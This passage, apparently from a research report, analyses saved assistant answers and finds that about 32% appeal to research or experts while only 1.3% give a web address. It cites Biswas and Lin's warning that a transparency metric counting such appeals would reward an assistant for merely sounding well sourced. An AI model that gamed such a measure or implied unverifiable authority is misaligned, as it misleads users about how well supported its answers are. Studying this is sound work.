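The saved records also contain little evidence that users could have inspected. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true ratio is less extreme, because the detector for such appeals was often wrong and the records had lost some of the sources that users saw on screen. Biswas and Lin warn that a transparency measure that counted both appeals to authority and web addresses would reward an assistant for sounding well sourced. Nobody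 graded the answers, so we can't tell from the records whether users questioned the right ones or the wrong ones.
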